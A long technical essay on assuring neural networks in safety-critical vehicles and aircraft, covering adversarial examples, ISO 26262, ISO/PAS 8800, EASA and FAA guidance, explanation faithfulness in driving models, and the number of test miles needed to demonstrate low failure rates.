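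A simplified calculation shows why they exist. Suppose a network computes a score by multiplying n pixel values by weights of about the same size w, some positive and some negative, and adding the results. If random noise changes every pixel by a small amount ε, most of the effects cancel out and the score shifts by roughly

ε × w × √n.

An attacker can instead choose the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight. Then nothing cancels and the score shifts by

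ε × w × n,

which is √n times as much. With five inputs the attacker's advantage is only about twofold, but with a million pixel values it is a thousandfold. Real networks are not linear, but over small distances many are close enough for the argument to hold. A detector can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail on an image that looks unchanged to a person.

Adversarial examples do not by themselves imply a high failure rate on the road, because rain and dirt do not alter images in ways tailored to a network's weights. But they do mean that a correct result on one photograph is weak evidence about similar photographs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki count boundary value analysis among the methods that apply to learned components without modification, since it treats the component as a black box. This seems generous for camera images, because nobody knows where in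 the space of possible images the boundary lies.

A network's performance can also drop when scenes differ from those in its training data, which engineers call a shift in distribution. For example, Abrecht and colleagues note that many data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. The car would then detect the rider but might expect them to move at walking pace. A scooter at 20 km/h covers 5.6 metres in a second, four times as far as someone walking at 5 km/h. The car itself can also cause a shift, for instance when an ageing sensor produces slightly different images of the same street.

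Even very rare unfamiliar scenes can push the rate of dangerous misses above the target. Suppose one encounter in a million is of a type absent from both the training and the test data, and the detector dangerously misses one in ten of the people in those encounters. That adds 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per encounter overall, more than thirty times the target, even if the detector never misses anyone else. The test results would not reveal these misses. The network might not flag a problem in use either, since it computes boxes and scores for any image it receives and can give high scores in unfamiliar scenes.

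### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 to see which of its techniques engineers could still use for neural networks. They counted 75, of which 34 concern individual software units, the level at which they assumed a network would be used. About 40 per cent of these 34 did not apply at all, such as the ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a set of weights. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together. Some worked unchanged, including fault injection, where testers deliberately break connections or change weights to see what happens. Most of the highly recommended techniques that remained usable belonged to the lower ASILs, which is a problem for a detector at ASIL D.

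The following year, Salay and Czarnecki examined what causes the loss. This time they counted 83 methods, apparently because they included eight coding guidelines. They weighted each method two if the standard highly recommends it and one if it only recommends it, then calculated what share of the total weight remains when one of two things is missing.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
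|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A deep network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation. Methods that require either one fail, which leaves at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods.

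These percentages measure how much of the standard an engineer can follow, not how much safety is lost. Nobody knows how much each technique reduces failures in ordinary software, and a ban on reusing variable names presumably contributes less than a thorough review. Still, the methods that can't be used on neural networks include inspection and walk-throughs, which engineers rely on heavily.

For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts, including engineers from Volvo, using a camera that detects animals as a simple example. The participants could not agree on how to fit a neural network into ISO 26262. They asked whether a network counts as a single software unit or as a larger component, what complete test coverage would mean, and which measure of accuracy should go into the requirements.

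A neural network's mistakes are systematic, like those of any other program, and every car running the same version shares them. This makes it hard to treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the numerical targets for hardware. Testers can estimate a network's error rate, as they can for a memory chip, but the errors look random only because the scenes vary, and the rate changes when the car moves to a different city.

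In the summer of 2017 the same team surveyed 49 practitioners, most of them in Europe, including 20 from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found features based on machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The researchers recruited this small sample through their own network and LinkedIn, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The results are better evidence of the state of the industry at the time than of what is possible. Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards were needed, because incremental updates to ISO 26262 would probably not close the gap.

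Some safety standards and guidance for AI now exist. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a safety lifecycle for AI to the lifecycle in ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The specification settles part of the workshops' question about classification, because it treats the network as an "AI model" within an "AI system", with safety requirements of its own. Researchers at the University of York have written guidance called AMLAS on building a safety case for a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends that guidance to systems that learn by trial and error. In aviation, Paul, Prince and colleagues based their argument in a 2026 report for the FAA on a few "overarching properties" of a system. Their approach is close to Salay's proposal that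 standards should state the intent of each technique and leave the details open.

Engineers therefore have far more guidance than they had in 2017, but the technical problems have changed less. Pavlitska and colleagues compared the current standards and concluded in 2026 that the standards still do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

### Why the most capable models are the hardest to assure

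Some neural networks are much easier to assure than a pedestrian detector. Researchers built an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, from small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, and recommends one of five manoeuvres. Each has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. Researchers have proved safety properties of these networks mathematically, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit of such exact methods at a few thousand neurons.

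Small size is only part of the reason. These networks also approximate something people already knew how to compute. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that engineers proposed the collision avoidance networks as a way to compress data that would not fit into certified avionics hardware. The uncompressed data already give the right answer for each situation, so the network has something very like a specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots as a compact network that replaces a slower algorithm, and engineers can compare the two. Engineers have no such reference for a network that detects pedestrians.

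Driving software has moved toward "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, even though Salay et al. (2017) recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage it. Such a network has no separate units with stable functions, and any internal structure that resembles them can change with the next training run. According to *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026), from the Chinese business publication 巨潮WAVE, Tesla replaced 300,000 lines of handwritten code with a neural network in the driving software it released in March 2024. Chinese manufacturers followed, first with designs divided into stages and then, in 2025 and 2026, with single networks and vision-language-action models.

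A vision-language-action model combines a language model that can process images with a part that plans the vehicle's path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is one of the few with published details. It receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then generates a path. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists about 11.08 billion parameters for the R1 version, some 800,000 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. Most of them are in the language model, and about 2.3 billion are in the part that generates the path.

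The requirements for such a model are even vaguer than those for a detector. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces Alpamayo's standing instruction: "You are a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions." The training data would be a better guide to what the model has learned and could substitute for a specification, but outside assessors do not have it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has released neither the 80,000 hours of driving it used for Alpamayo 1 nor the training recipe.

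The model's language component also builds on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that was not made for driving. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) separates the assurance that a model provider must supply from what the vehicle's engineers can add. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

More parameters do not always mean better driving. KE:SAI trained a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters in less than a day, and it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in one simulator. The assurance problem remains because the smaller model is still about 5,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network and learns the whole task from camera images.

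Capability and assurance seem to conflict mainly because end-to-end networks remove the boundaries between modules. In a modular system, the perception module passes the planning module a list of objects, and anything not on the list is lost. A pedestrian's hesitant posture, for example, might be visible in the image but not be on the list. An end-to-end network can use such information, which is one reason developers prefer it. But the list also lets an engineer set a requirement for perception, such as 3 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter, measure whether perception meets it, and add an independent check. Without the list, the engineer can set targets only for the driving as a whole.

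### Whether interpretability closes the gap

If people could understand how a network reaches its outputs, they could again use many of the verification methods that are lost with neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki note that reviewers would not need a specification to spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. They also propose a new requirement for testers to establish why a test passed. One of the two main training difficulties in KE:SAI's work on driving models was the "copycat problem", in which a model learns to continue what the car was already doing instead of responding to the road. Such a model passes many tests for the wrong reason, because continuing is usually right.

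The plain-language explanation that Alpamayo appears to offer may not determine its path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the path generator has access to the language model's internal results at every layer, including those from the images as well as from the written explanation. The path can therefore depend on information that is not in the explanation.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) tests whether a driving model's explanation affects its planned path by replacing the explanation with other text and leaving the camera images unchanged. As a control, it puts the model's own explanation back in by the same method, and the path comes out identical. If the car still plans to stop after "stop for the pedestrian" is replaced with "the road is clear", the explanation was not what made it stop. If the path changes, the text has some influence, though it may still leave out other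 causes.

NVIDIA gave Alpamayo 1.5 additional training to make its explanations and actions consistent, which suggests that they do not match automatically. Consistency is also limited evidence of safety, because if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the explanation and the path can match and both be wrong. Generating the explanation also adds delay, which matters when a car has less than a second to react. In measurements of Alpamayo-R1, generating text took 78.5 per cent of the total processing time.

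Specialists at a seminar in April 2024 did not agree on minimum requirements for explainability, according to Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. Participants also saw a conflict between designing a system to be explainable and getting the best performance from an end-to-end one. For now, explanations can help developers find faults, but none of this work turns an explanation into an upper bound on the failure rate, which the safety case needs.

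### Missing methods and actual danger

A defender of neural networks can reply that these are gaps in the methods, and that a network may drive safely even if nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The defender can add that conventional perception software was never fully specified either. Before deep learning, a programmer might have written rules about edges, shapes and radar echoes. A reviewer could have checked that the code followed those rules, but not that they would detect every pedestrian.

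There is much truth in this. Rueß and Burton separate safety problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by the technique. Similarly, Abrecht et al. regard the open-ended environment and the difficulty of evaluation as concerns for any component of an automated vehicle, and only concerns about data and network characteristics as specific to deep learning. On this view, the semantic gap comes mostly from the task, and going back to handwritten code would not close it. The loss of traceability, code review and meaningful coverage comes from the technique. Handwritten rules would restore these, but the detector would probably miss more people.

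Engineers could accept an incomplete specification for older perception software because it did not have to meet a target like 3 × 10⁻⁹ by itself. Borg et al. observed in 2019 that the automated features then on the market all relied on a human driver in their safety arguments. In a driverless car, perception must meet such a target by itself, and no earlier perception software offers a precedent for showing that it does.

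## What standards and regulators accept for neural networks

Aviation is clearest about which assurance level a neural network can hold. European guidance currently goes up to only DAL C, and the best-documented American case is at DAL D. General industrial guidance classifies AI technologies without naming a maximum SIL, and car standards leave manufacturers to make their own safety argument. None of these standards or guidance documents provides a recognised way to claim a rate like 3 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter for a network.

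### Europe's limit for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance is a "concept paper" and not law, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions. It covers systems that assist a person (EASA's Level 1) and systems that share tasks with a person who oversees them (Level 2).

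In this guidance, EASA accepts a machine-learning component only if nothing in it needs DAL A or B. EASA has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

The highest level still open to neural networks is DAL C, which covers major failure conditions, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. A failure that could kill even a few people counts as hazardous or catastrophic, so the function needs DAL B or A. If aviation's scheme applied to driverless cars, a pedestrian detector would be well outside the limit.

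EASA also does not allow items inside a machine-learning component to be assigned a lower level than the function they serve on the grounds that an independent component protects against their errors. Aircraft designers can often do this for other components. For a function at DAL A, for example, one of two independent components might be at DAL A and the other at DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret EASA's restriction to mean that being part of a larger system does not reduce the requirements on the network. This matters to anyone planning to put guards around a network, because a guard would normally justify less stringent requirements for the component it protects.

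The training method is less of an obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance as limited to offline supervised learning, with labelled examples and frozen weights. Most pedestrian detectors would qualify. The 2024 guidance is slightly broader than that, because it also has objectives for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

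### The steps of learning assurance

Below the limit, an applicant must carry out what EASA calls learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new or disturbed inputs. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the main steps would be as follows.

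1. **Requirements.** Engineers write down what the component must do and define its operating conditions as a set of parameters, such as distance, light and visibility. They also require it to detect inputs from outside those conditions.
2. **Data.** They set quality requirements for the data, collect images that match the operating conditions and check the labels. They then divide the images into a training set, a validation set for use during training, and a test set that they keep for verification.
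3. **Training.** They record the design of the network, the loss function and how it relates to the required performance. They also have to provide generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network may do on new images.
4. **Verification of the model.** They measure performance on the test set and check the model against its requirements. They examine whether small changes to an image upset it anywhere in its operating conditions, and how it behaves in adverse ones.
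5. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's processor, check that the conversion has not harmed it, and repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted version.
6. **Operation.** The system monitors its inputs, outputs and level of confidence. The operator's data feed a continuing safety assessment, with thresholds that the developers chose in advance.

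Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so the diagram becomes a W.

These steps restore some of the traceability that neural networks lose. An investigator can trace a model back to its training run and raw data, which may help find the cause of a fault. But no step connects an individual weight to a requirement. The objectives also state what to achieve but not how, and according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. For example, it is very difficult to show that a runway detector is stable throughout its operating conditions when nobody can list all the images those conditions might produce.

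When applicants can only partly meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, EASA expects them to consider extra protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. This protection can compensate only for gaps in those two areas, not for a weak safety assessment.

Like DO-178C, learning assurance produces no failure rate. Rushby's explanation of why rigour helps is that it makes a perfect program more likely, but this does not carry over to a perception network. Careful data collection and training should make the network's mistakes rarer, but these steps do not establish how rare.

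### European rules still in draft

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not responded to them or published the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Britain has its own regulator, the CAA, but its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to EASA's first concept paper for guidance.

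In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation ended on 12 August.

The draft could weaken the rule against lowering assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes a "net safety benefit" provision that would let applicants request a reduction of one level if they show that an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not drop below a fixed minimum. Applicants could not rely on the provision yet, because this is one writer's summary of a draft. If adopted, it would be a notable change, because certification has traditionally considered the effects of a system's failure and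 given no credit for accidents the system prevents.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, which has worked on AI since 2019, is writing an industry standard for meeting such rules, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes a draft that covers supervised learning with frozen weights up to DAL C, so an applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

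The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, with reinforcement learning to follow in a later issue. EASA worried mainly about whether the standard would be ready in time for its rulemaking.

The draft and EASA's guidance agree on aircraft but differ on air traffic control. The draft covers air traffic software up to European software assurance level 2, which EASA's table places alongside DAL C. EASA currently excludes that level, so a developer could follow the draft in full and still have a system EASA would not accept.

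The committee's presentation also mixes two ideas of what makes a model correct. It describes a deployed model as ordinary software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These descriptions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model errs no more often than its requirement allows. A detector that misses one person in a thousand could then be correct, and whether it qualifies would depend on who sets the threshold and how the developer shows that the model meets it.

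### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA objects instead that the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The agency has been working through real applications, starting with low-criticality functions and models that stop learning before deployment. Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a way to show compliance and record it in an "issue paper".

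Collins Aerospace used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, the network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a simple function. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function needed no more than DAL D, and both sides could focus on what evidence a neural network requires without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its intended operating conditions. The paper explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, which tools it used and how it set the training parameters. It also included test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of an advisory function. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a method of compliance for several of its equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of a larger software program, the FAA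 did not lower its demands.

The case shows that existing American procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it is a weak precedent for a pedestrian detector. DAL D corresponds to a failure rate of about 10⁻³ per hour, whereas the worked budget for the car allowed about 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous misses per hour, some 30,000 times fewer. Collins could also compare its network with the slower algorithm it replaced. The published account is not independent, because one of its three writers, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, but it makes clear how modest the function is.

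For later applications, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- the expected error when it processes new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
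- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The last of these shows why a perception network is so much harder to approve. For a network with five numerical inputs, developers could test 20 values of each input in every combination with 3.2 million examples. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible black-and-white images of 1,000 pixels. Most are noise, but nobody can specify exactly which ones show a street. Developers therefore have to argue that a sample of images is representative, which is a much weaker kind of completeness than testing every combination.

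Another American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its conclusions come from a 2021–2024 project that reviewed methods of verification and monitoring during flight.

### Technology classes in industry

Outside aviation, the most general guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that accompanies the IEC 61508 family. It includes an example scheme that classifies an AI component by how the system uses it and how well engineers can assure the technology. The table lists the usage levels, each with an example from a car.

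| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make automated decisions | Detecting pedestrians for emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no automated decisions | Reporting a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, can make automated decisions | Generating part of the braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, makes no automated decisions | Suggesting test cases to an engineer |
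| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Choosing quieter streets, so that emergencies are rarer |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Recommending music |

Technologies fall into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology using existing safety standards alone. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the job, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk. For Class III, existing standards do not suffice, and no known additional methods would achieve that reduction.

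Components of one product can fall into different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. ISO/IEC consider the deep learning model itself more likely to be Class II or III. A safety certificate for the computer or its libraries therefore does not cover the network that runs on them.

The scheme has no solution for a Class III network at any usage level from A1 to C. Engineers can use such a network only at level D, where strict separation keeps it from affecting the safety function. Pedestrian detection for braking is at level A1, so an assessor who accepts the scheme has to decide whether the detector is Class II.

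The report does not settle that question or assign a SIL to either class. The definition of Class II depends on "the necessary risk reduction", which suggests that the answer could change with the target. The same detector might be Class II in a slow warehouse robot, where it must reduce risk tenfold, and Class III in a driverless taxi. The scheme helps engineers state the problem clearly, but they still need evidence that their additional methods achieve the required rate.

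For such evidence, ISO/IEC recommend three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, such as robustness, then select methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the results. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists possible performance measures for single pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. For a pedestrian detector, sequence measures matter most, because consecutive misses use up the time for braking.

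TR 5469 is informative and contains no requirements. ISO and IEC planned to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, that would contain requirements. IEC 61508 itself has very little on AI. The tables of software techniques in its 2010 edition include the use of AI to correct faults, and advise against it at SIL 2 and above. That entry predates modern deep learning and does not describe a neural network that processes camera images. ISO/IEC note that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. Egawa and Mariani report that the working group prepared TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, so a later edition of IEC 61508 may adopt some of the report's ideas.

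### Standards for cars

Three documents are particularly relevant to a driverless car's perception, and none sets a failure rate or a maximum ASIL for a neural network.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, the manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and changes the design or restricts its use. It must then argue that the remaining dangerous scenarios, including those nobody has thought of, are sufficiently rare. To support this argument, the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion and derives validation targets from it, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. The standard describes how to set the criterion and targets but leaves their values to the manufacturer.

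ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI systems in vehicles. Engineers derive the network's safety requirements from those of the car, manage the data through a separate lifecycle, and verify the trained model. They then write an assurance argument and monitor the system after release. Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but ISO/PAS 8800 sets no upper limit on the assurance level.

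UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address or justify not addressing, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for the developer to define indicators that would show in service whether the safety case still holds. It sets no pass mark for any particular technology. In aviation, the committee behind ED-324 drew on UL 4600.

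A car manufacturer therefore has more freedom than an aircraft manufacturer, but less to rely on. Nobody will refuse the detector merely because its function is at ASIL D, but there is no list of objectives the manufacturer could complete to earn the network an ASIL D rating that assessors generally accept. The manufacturer has to defend its own criterion and evidence, including to the authorities that approve vehicles. Buyers should also read claims of "ASIL D" carefully, because for a driving computer they normally concern the hardware and basic software.

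### Railways and nuclear power

Railways need neural networks less than cars do, because signalling keeps trains apart by controlling which sections of track they may enter, without image recognition. The need arises when a driverless train on an open line must detect a person or a fallen tree. Like IEC 61508, the 2011 European railway software standard EN 50128 had an entry advising against AI for fault correction. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. A railway engineer cannot use either the old entry or the general classification in TR 5469 to claim a SIL for an obstacle detector.

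Nuclear regulators have been cautious about software since long before deep learning. In the United Kingdom, they limit the reliability that a safety case may claim for any single computer-based system, usually to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, however good the evidence. This limits only what may be claimed, so it is compatible with Rushby's observation that testing typically supports about 10⁻³.

If a reactor needs more protection than this, its designers have to add a second system that works differently. The Sizewell B power station, for example, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic devices, so a software fault in the first cannot occur in the second.

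The cap is workable because a reactor rarely needs its protection system. If the system is needed once a year and just meets the cap, it would fail about once in 10,000 years. But the car in the worked example has ten encounters an hour in which a miss could be dangerous. At 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter, it would have one such miss every thousand hours. If one in ten of those misses killed someone, the car would cause 10⁻⁴ deaths per hour, about 300 times the rate for the average American driver.

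Two fully independent systems at the cap would reach 10⁻⁸ per encounter, still about three times too high. It is also hard to see why a neural network should get the same credit as conventional software that engineers have reviewed line by line.

### Whether a ceiling makes sense

Regulators can defend a ceiling by pointing to doubt about the safety case itself. Suppose a developer argues that a detector dangerously misses one person in a billion encounters, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the rate might be one in a thousand. The rate the assessor should expect is then

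0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per encounter,

which is ten thousand times worse than the claim. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument. To justify 3 × 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to put that possibility at no more than about two in a million. Few people could honestly be so sure of a new kind of argument about a new technology. A fixed ceiling also protects assessors from pressure to accept ever more optimistic calculations.

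Developers can reply that the same doubt applies to conventional software, which regulators accept at DAL A even though its safety arguments can also fail, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. If that doubt were enough to justify a ceiling on assurance levels, it would limit every technology. The difference must be experience, since aviation has used critical software for decades and has hardly used neural networks. But a ceiling slows the collection of experience at the levels where it is missing. Experience at DAL D helps, but using a network to advise on cruising altitudes provides little evidence about how well networks detect obstacles.

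A ceiling can also lead to deaths if it excludes a network that would have prevented accidents no conventional system can. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, want helicopters to detect unforeseen obstacles and recalculate a safe path. Such functions could easily exceed the present limit, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as a consensus and do not ask regulators to abolish. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that some AI applications enable safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve, but insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

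Developers may also avoid the ceiling by presenting a network's output as advice. The assurance level then falls because a person is supposed to check the output, even if that person lacks the time or means to do so. EASA warns in its paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The nuclear industry's form of ceiling addresses these objections better than an outright exclusion. It limits how much credit a safety case can take for a component, but designers may still install the component if other protection provides the rest of the required safety. Under such a ceiling, a network that detects obstacles could make a helicopter safer if the helicopter is already acceptably safe without it. The ceiling does not help a driverless car in a city, which is not acceptably safe without its perception system.

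The table compares the sectors as they apply to a network with frozen weights.

| Sector | What a network can be credited with | Position of a function like pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Europe | Up to DAL C, with no reduction of level inside the component | Outside the limit, because a failure could kill |
| Aircraft, United States | DAL D in the Collins case; other methods agreed case by case | No precedent at the necessary level |
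| Air traffic systems, Europe | Up to software assurance level 3; the draft ED-324 would go to level 2 | Outside the limit if a failure could directly kill |
| General industry | No SIL; acceptance depends on technology class and usage level | Possible only if the developer can show that the network is Class II |
| Cars | No maximum level and no set failure rate | Allowed if the manufacturer's own argument succeeds |
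| Railways | No recognised SIL for a network | No established route |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | No separate figure for networks; about 10⁻⁴ per demand for any single computer-based system | About 30,000 times short of the worked target |

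## Estimating a neural network's failure rate by testing

No standard gives a neural network credit for a rate like 3 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter, so a developer might try to measure the rate directly. Testers can count a network's failures without understanding how the network works, but demonstrating a low failure rate requires a lot of testing.

### Failure-free miles

Suppose a car fails dangerously at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it drives for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt). After a clean test, either the rate is below λ or the car was lucky. To keep the probability of that luck at 5 per cent or less, the tester needs

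e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

The tester can then claim 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ. This means that a car with a rate of λ or higher would have passed the test at most one time in twenty, not that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough. For 99 per cent confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3.

The rule works equally well for hours, miles or encounters. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to the failure rates in IEC 61508. To show fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, a system must run for 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

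Suppose the human rate of road deaths is 1.25 per 100 million miles, a round figure slightly above the 2025 American average. A driverless car must then drive 3 / (1.25 × 10⁻⁸) = 240 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe, and 2.4 billion to show that it is ten times safer. In a widely cited RAND Corporation study of 2016, Kalra and Paddock used the same method but got 275 million miles for the first figure, because they used a lower human rate of 1.09 (recounted by Zhao, Salako and colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

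A hundred test cars driving day and night at 30 mph would take nine years to cover 240 million miles. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 19 months, but the cars would be carrying the public before anyone had shown that they were safe. The same fleet would take 16 years to cover 2.4 billion miles.

The car also has to be much safer than the developer claims to have a good chance of passing. A car that matched human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 240 million miles, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without one. A car ten times safer would have a 74 per cent chance. If somebody dies, the developer can still make the claim, but needs more miles.

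| Deaths during the test | Miles to show parity | Miles to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 2.4 billion |
| 1 | 380 million | 3.8 billion |
| 2 | 500 million | 5.0 billion |
| 5 | 840 million | 8.4 billion |
| 10 | 1.4 billion | 14 billion |

The first death adds 140 million miles to the distance required for the parity test. These figures hold only if the tester decided beforehand how many deaths to allow. A tester who extends the test after every death gives an unsafe car repeated chances to pass, so the true confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

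Smaller improvements in safety take longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to drive a car 20 per cent safer than human drivers about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer at all. Over that distance, the car would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. Testers could not reliably distinguish such similar rates over a shorter distance.

For the pedestrian detector, the rule requires 3 / (3 × 10⁻⁹), or a billion, encounters without a dangerous miss. At ten encounters an hour and 30 mph, that is 3 billion miles. Counting misses instead of deaths does not shorten the test here because, although misses are more common, the detector has only a small share of the car's risk budget.

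### Extrapolating from past tests

This problem arose in aviation long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

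Butler and Finelli also examined whether a "reliability growth model" could shorten testing. Programmers normally correct each fault they find, so a program improves during testing, and the model extrapolates that trend. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

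Testing finds the common faults early, so the faults that remain are rare ones. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces IBM data in which about a third of the faults in large systems would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Each successive fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

Zhao and his co-authors object to a similar extrapolation for driverless cars, which predicts deaths from how often safety drivers take over. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) puts the rate of these "disengagements" five orders of magnitude above the rate of deaths. A developer would have to know the ratio for the car in question, and could learn it only by observing deaths. Retraining may also remove many harmless disengagements without affecting the rare fatal errors.

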